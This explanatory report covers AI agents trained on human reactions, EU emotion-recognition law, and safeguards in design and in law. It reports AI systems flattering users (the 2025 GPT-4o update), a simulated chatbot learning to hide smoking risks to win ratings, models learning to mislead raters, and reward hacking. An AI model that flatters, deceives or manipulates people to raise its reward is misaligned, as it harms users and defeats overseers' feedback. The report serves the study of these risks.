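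A milder version of the problem has reached real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

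Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People may sincerely enjoy hearing that their plan to quit their job is brilliant, and a smile detector would correctly record that enjoyment.

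Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the update doesn't isolate the effect of training on ratings. The company also had no test for flattery in its release process, so it can't say how much each change contributed.

### Changing the person

An agent can also increase its reward by making people easier to please. Williams and colleagues built a simplified version of this with simulated users who asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and tended to give the chatbot higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The researchers accept that this setting is unrealistic, but it shows that even in conversations of only two exchanges, a chatbot can learn to influence what users do because of how they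 will feel later.

Real changes in people would take much longer. The best evidence comes from a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, who registered their main questions in advance, according to the companion report *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

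People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

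The random assignment to different voices is more informative about design. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. For the same amount of use, they were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users. This counts against the idea that any chatbot designed to produce emotion will make people dependent. But the advantages of both voices faded among people who used them a lot, and nobody had trained either voice to increase usage.

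*Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found a weaker link between usage and loneliness. Among people who already used companion chatbots, session length had no significant direct relationship with loneliness. The two were linked indirectly, through problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control. Heavier users also had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to chatbots because they had few friends.

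This evidence suggests that a developer could fail to notice a chatbot learning to make someone lonely to get more of their attention, because growing dependence and growing enjoyment can both lead to more smiles and longer conversations. It doesn't show that a chatbot has learned to do this.

### Deliberate ratings can mislead too

The strongest evidence of harm comes from ratings that people, or simulated people, gave on purpose. Flattery in GPT-4o and the lies about bookings both involved thumbs-up buttons. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on paid raters' judgements also learned to mislead those raters about factual and coding questions. However, a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater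 who will judge it, so it has less chance to exploit that person's weaknesses than it has with a user.

Switching from affective signals to ratings would therefore not remove the problem. Involuntary reactions are also plausibly harder to fake when the person is the one faking. It is harder to produce a brain's error response out of politeness than to give a good rating, and the same may be true of a spontaneous laugh. The advantage is smaller for smiles, since the students who struggled with a broken web form smiled without being pleased.

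The sincerity of involuntary reactions doesn't help when the agent is misleading the person. Someone who wrongly believes that their flight is booked will smile sincerely. Involuntary reactions may even make manipulation easier, because people can't withhold them on reflection. A user who notices that a chatbot is flattering them can decide not to press the thumbs-up button, but they may already have smiled.

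One advantage of continuous signals over a single rating is that they can capture later reactions. A traveller who thanked the chatbot for the booking will be dismayed at the airport, and a camera or microphone that was still recording could pick that up. A thumbs-up would stay in the training data unless the traveller went back to change it. But the agent would have to connect the dismay with something it said weeks earlier, and agents already struggle to match reactions with events a few seconds apart.

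Researchers could test whether ratings or involuntary reactions are easier to exploit by training the same agent once on each, giving it equal opportunities to deceive people, and later asking those people whether it had done what they wanted. None of the experiments with taxis, jokes or chatbots made that comparison.

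## Safeguards in design and in law

Several safeguards could stop an agent from pursuing smiles at its user's expense, but most have had little testing, and some need the deliberate feedback that reactions were supposed to replace. European Union law mainly restricts where companies may use emotion recognition and requires them to tell people about it. It contains few rules about what an agent may learn from the results.

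### Treating a reaction as evidence

An agent that treats smiles as evidence has no reason to cause meaningless ones. Take the music robot with a perfect detector, whose owner smiles during 60% of songs if they like the music and 30% if they don't. A smile raises its belief that they like the music from 50% to 67%, and a song without one lowers it to 36%. The robot expects a smile during 45% of songs, so its average belief after the next song will be

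0.45 × 67% + 0.55 × 36% ≈ 50%

which is where it started. It will learn something from the song, but it can't plan to become more convinced that its owner is pleased. If it asks the owner to say "cheese", they will smile whether or not they like the music, so its belief should stay at 50%. This works only if the observation model takes the robot's own behaviour into account. A robot that ignored its request would treat the smile as spontaneous and raise its belief to 67%.

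Such a robot also gains nothing by lying about the electricity bill, since its goal is to get the bill paid, not to please its owner. It could still change what its owner wants. Cui and colleagues assume in their formal problem that the person's reward function stays fixed, so an agent built on it could not represent such a change.

Keeping track of uncertainty also helps when mistakes are serious. In the live taxi test, the agent acted on the ranking of the objects it considered most likely. That is reasonable in a game, but suppose a household robot is 60% sure that its owner wants a box of old letters thrown away. If throwing them out is worth 1 when the robot is right and −10 when it is wrong, the expected value is −3.4. A robot that acted on the most likely preference would throw the letters out, while one that weighed both possibilities would leave them alone.

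The taxi agent usually did better than chance, which shows that an agent can learn from reactions in this way. But the taxi could influence its observers only by driving, so the test couldn't show whether this design would keep an agent from manipulating people. The design's main drawback is that it needs a good observation model, since a bad one can make the agent steadily more certain of something false.

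### Asking when a reaction is unclear

A robot can respond to a frown or a hesitation by asking a question. A frown has many possible causes, and the person can say which one it was. Stiber and colleagues built a robot arm that paused and asked about possible errors, and it detected its mistakes sooner than one that waited for people to report them.

In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale University, describes an experiment on how robots should ask for feedback. People played a version of the video game Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot beside them. They could press a button to tell the robot that it had done well or badly, but they were busy playing and didn't press it much. So the researchers had the robot remind them, either before or after it tried something new. Some reminders asked for feedback "so I can be a better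 teammate" and others "so we can be a better team". People didn't give more feedback with the second wording, but they felt that their feedback was more helpful.

Candon points out that constant reminders would annoy people and might make them play worse. She suggests that it may be good to ask when a person visibly reacts, but her team had not yet tested this.

Whether a robot should interrupt its owner with a question depends on how much the answer could improve its decision. Suppose that playing a song is worth 1 if the owner likes the music and −1 if they don't, and silence is worth 0. If the robot is 63% sure that they like it, playing the song has an expected value of 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26. If it asks first and gets an honest answer, it will play the song only if they like it, for an expected value of 0.63. The answer is worth the difference, 0.37. At 95% certainty, it would be worth 0.05.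 If each interruption has a value of −0.1 to the owner, the robot should ask in the first case and play the song without asking in the second.

A robot that asks only when someone frowns will miss cases where it has misled them, because a person who wrongly believes a bill has been paid has no reason to frown. It would also need to ask some questions at random. People's answers, like their smiles, may still be merely polite.

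### Combining reactions with deliberate feedback

Candon began her doctorate hoping to teach robots from implicit feedback alone. During the pandemic, she recorded people's faces while they played Space Invaders online with an artificial teammate. From their expressions, gaze and head orientation, her team could predict "decently well" which of the teammate's behaviours they preferred, although she gives no figure. But people often reacted to something other than the teammate. One player looked confused and upset, as if the teammate had done something wrong, but she had just lost her first life when an alien hit her ship. Candon concluded that implicit feedback was too hard to use by itself.

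Her current project combines the two kinds of feedback while a person and a robot make pizza together. The person can press a button to tell the robot it did a good or bad job, and the robot also watches what they do. If it hands them an ingredient and they move it aside, it was probably the wrong one for that moment. In July 2025, the person's actions were the only implicit feedback the system used, and Candon planned to add facial reactions and gestures. The project is therefore not yet evidence that facial reactions add much to button feedback. She combines the two kinds because she thinks people will soon stop using a household robot that needs endless correction, such as one that still needs to be told after three days that the blankets go on the couch.

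The simplest way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to apply Bayes' rule to both, but the results can be strange when they conflict. Suppose the owner of the music robot presses the skip button. With the probabilities used earlier for that button, the robot's belief that they like the music falls from 50% to 12%. The owner then smiles politely during the next four songs. With the imperfect detector, each detected smile multiplies the odds that they like the music by about 1.7, so four of them bring the belief back to 52%. An owner who has asked for something to stop would reasonably be annoyed if the robot resumed it because of a few polite smiles. A developer could prevent this by letting reactions adjust the details of what the robot does but never overrule an instruction.

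Speech is harder to classify. Candon gives the example of someone sarcastically saying "good job" to a robot. The words are explicit feedback, but the tone reverses their meaning.

Combining facial expressions with button presses works best when the two fail for different reasons. A button press can correct a misreading of a polite smile or of a reaction to a lost game. It offers much less protection against flattery, because people may both smile at it and give it a thumbs-up.

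### Fitting the observation model to one person

An agent can misjudge people whose faces show less than average, or who smile more out of politeness, unless it learns how each person reacts. Cui and colleagues expect a single way of interpreting reactions to be useful for people in general, but to work better when trained for a particular person. They add that such training may protect groups that are poorly represented in the original data. Parreira and colleagues' error detector improved with some data from the same person, although their test probably exaggerated the gain.

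However, the owner would have to rate many songs. With ten songs they like and ten they dislike, each measured rate of smiling could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points, so it would be hard to tell an owner who smiles at 60% of the songs they like and 30% of those they dislike from one who smiles equally often at both. With 40 of each, a difference of that size would be fairly clear, but 80 ratings is a lot to ask of the owner of a robot that was supposed to learn without ratings.

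A developer could reduce the number by starting from an average person and adjusting gradually as ratings come in. The agent would also have to keep updating, because illness or getting used to the robot can change how someone reacts.

A personal model also creates a privacy risk, because it is a detailed record of how one person shows pleasure, boredom and distress. A company that wanted to keep that person talking could use it to choose when to act.

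### Checking with people later

Developers can also ask people days or weeks later whether the agent did what they wanted. This would catch many failures where the person was sincerely pleased at the time, such as the traveller whose flight was never booked. It would also show whether people were glad they had spent the extra time talking to a chatbot, which Chai Research did not ask its users.

This kind of check has to include enough people. A chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained might harm only 2% of its users. If a developer interviewed 100 users chosen at random, there would be a 13% chance that none of them had been harmed. With 250 users, the chance would be below 1%. Some harmed users might also say they were satisfied, so the developer should check what happened to users as well as what they thought of it.

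Later opinions can also be unreliable. People misremember, like the participants who chose the longer cold-water trial. If an agent gradually makes someone dependent on it, that person may be delighted with the result. One remedy is to ask people beforehand what they hope for, much as Hibbard would let people as they are now judge the future. If an owner says in January that they want to see their friends more often, but by June sees only the robot, the developer has a warning sign that doesn't depend on how the owner feels in June.

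The developer should keep some of these later answers out of training. If they all become part of the reward, the agent may learn to influence them too, and the developer will have no independent measure to check the agent against.

### Limiting how far training follows the signal

If a signal is only roughly right, a developer can limit how much the agent changes in response to it. The KL penalty and Chai's method of choosing among a few candidate replies both do this. If the original model would write a particular manipulative reply 1% of the time, picking the best of four replies can raise that to at most 3.9%, or 7.7% with eight, while training without such a limit could raise it to 100%.

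The limit restricts good changes as much as bad ones, so an agent that starts out unhelpful will improve less. It also gives little protection if the starting model already behaves badly. For example, a new model held close to a companion chatbot that pressures people to stay would keep pressuring them.

The best evidence that the size of the change matters comes from Meta's experiment with hearts, where the smaller weight reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it. Developers cannot know in advance which weight is safe, but they could raise it in small steps and stop when people's later opinions of the agent begin to worsen.

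### Consent and performed reactions

Cui and colleagues name three risks of misusing their method. The first is that biased data could make an agent behave unexpectedly around people unlike those it was trained on. They stress that the software interprets a reaction in a particular situation, and that nobody should take its output as a description of the person.

Another risk is that companies or political groups could record people's reactions without consent. They might watch someone's face during an advertisement or a political message to infer their views on sensitive topics, or to make the next message more persuasive. The same mapping from faces to approval that gives an agent feedback would work just as well for these purposes.

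Finally, people may fake reactions to steer the agent. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that tries to move through busy corridors without disturbing anyone. A visitor who learned that it gives way to people who look annoyed could scowl whenever they wanted it out of their way, leaving everyone else in the corridor worse off.

Someone who knows that a robot is reading their face may stop reacting naturally, even if they don't want to exploit it, because their expressions affect what it does. An owner who has learned that laughing at a pun brings more puns may hold back a laugh they would have enjoyed. Others may exaggerate their reactions, as some museum visitors apparently did when they trained Mario.

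Performed reactions can be useful when the person and the agent want the same thing. If the owner smiles at nearly every song they like and deliberately keeps a straight face for the others, their smiles become better evidence of their taste than spontaneous ones. But performing makes reactions less informative when the person has something to fear. Suppose contented call-centre workers smile 60% of the time and unhappy ones 30%. If a manager installs a camera and both groups start smiling 90% of the time, smiles no longer help identify who is unhappy.

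This makes it difficult to get natural reactions with full consent. Cui and colleagues waited until the end of each session to explain the study to participants. That works for a short laboratory session, but a company can't reasonably wait until the end of a robot's life to tell its owner what the camera was for. People who know about the camera may relax as they get used to it, but by then they may also have forgotten what they agreed to.

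### The EU's ban at work and in education

The most detailed rules on emotion recognition are in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned companies from selling or using AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

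Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the ban. They doubted the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does so inconsistently. They also worried about the imbalance of power, because employees and students can't easily refuse.

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so the ban protects job applicants, trainees and volunteers as well as employees, and it applies to remote work. A call centre may track anger in its customers, for instance to help staff deal with it, but not in its employees. Software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls is illegal even if its purpose is to prevent conflict. An employee may use emotion recognition for their own training, as long as the results don't reach the people who decide on pay or promotion.

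In education, the ban covers institutions of every level and online teaching. The Commission specifically includes software that infers students' interest and attention. A robot tutor that used a child's valence and engagement as its reward, like the one Goren Gordon and colleagues put in preschool classrooms, would therefore probably be illegal in an EU school. People may still use a language app with emotion recognition at home, but a school may not require its students to use it.

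The exceptions are narrow. An employer may use emotion recognition to help an autistic employee, but not to look for burnout or depression or to monitor general stress. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't count. An employer could detect boredom in someone who operates dangerous machinery, for example, but could not then use the data to judge that person's performance.

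### Smiles, text and the definition of emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of moving. The wording of the ban doesn't include this limit to biometric data, but the Commission thinks it applies there too. The ban therefore covers software that infers emotion from how someone types, but not from what they write.

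On this reading, the law would treat the chatbots described earlier differently from the robots. Jaques and colleagues' rewards for cheerful messages and for "ha" were based on text alone, so they would not count as emotion recognition. A voice assistant that detects frustration in someone's tone would count. It is unclear whether Chang and colleagues' system would. The Commission lists eye tracking among its examples of biometric data, but preferring one answer to another may not be an emotion or an intention.

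The law also distinguishes between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion. The Commission's guidelines count concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that the person is smiling. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, even though they are employees.

This could favour cruder designs. A robot that simply counted smiles as reward might fall outside the definition, while one that tried to work out whether each smile was sincere would fall inside it. The first robot is more likely to pursue smiles for their own sake. A regulator could respond that rewarding smiles means treating them as a sign of happiness, and the Commission does say that expressions count once someone uses them to infer emotions. It also warns companies against avoiding the ban by calling emotions "attitudes".

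A commentary in EUobserver argues that companies could exploit the unclear boundary between detecting, identifying and inferring emotions. The Commission has partly addressed this by applying the ban to both identifying and inferring emotions, but simple detection remains exempt.

### Emotion recognition at home and the duty to inform

Companies in the EU may generally use emotion recognition outside work and education, but a separate rule in the AI Act bans using it to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion robot that made its owner seriously isolated might break that rule, although it would be hard to prove that the robot caused the isolation.

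The AI Act also classifies permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, so it must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidelines include in this category smartwatches that detect feelings from data such as heart rate. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Products already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

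The amendment did not postpone the duty to inform people. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, whether the software analyses them live or from a recording. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they must do so no later than the person's first contact with the system. Organisations that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

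The notice need not include the purpose of the system, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. This rule would therefore allow a company to tell its customers that an assistant recognises emotions without mentioning that it also trains on those emotions. Data protection law requires further disclosures, as William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* points out, and these would normally include the purpose.

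The AI Act exempts private use, so someone whose household robot reads their dinner guests' faces has no duty under the Act to warn them, although the company that runs the robot's software might.

### Rules elsewhere and company restrictions

In the United States, the most relevant laws are state laws, which mostly concern biometric data in general. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. Since 2020, employers in the state have also had to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse a video interview. Britain's data protection regulator warned organisations in October 2022 that it had yet to see emotion analysis technology that complied with data protection law.

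Some companies restricted emotion recognition before the EU did. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would no longer infer emotions, and gave existing customers a year to stop using the feature. Natasha Crampton, who led responsible AI at the company, cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across groups and regions, and privacy concerns. Microsoft kept the technology for some accessibility tools, such as an app that describes people's surroundings to blind users.

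Withdrawing a single feature is less effective now that general-purpose models can judge emotion from a video or recording on request. Companies instead limit what their customers may do with these models. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies, for example, forbid inferring people's emotions at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons, a rule that closely matches the EU's ban. The policies still allow developers to build a companion that infers its owner's mood at home.
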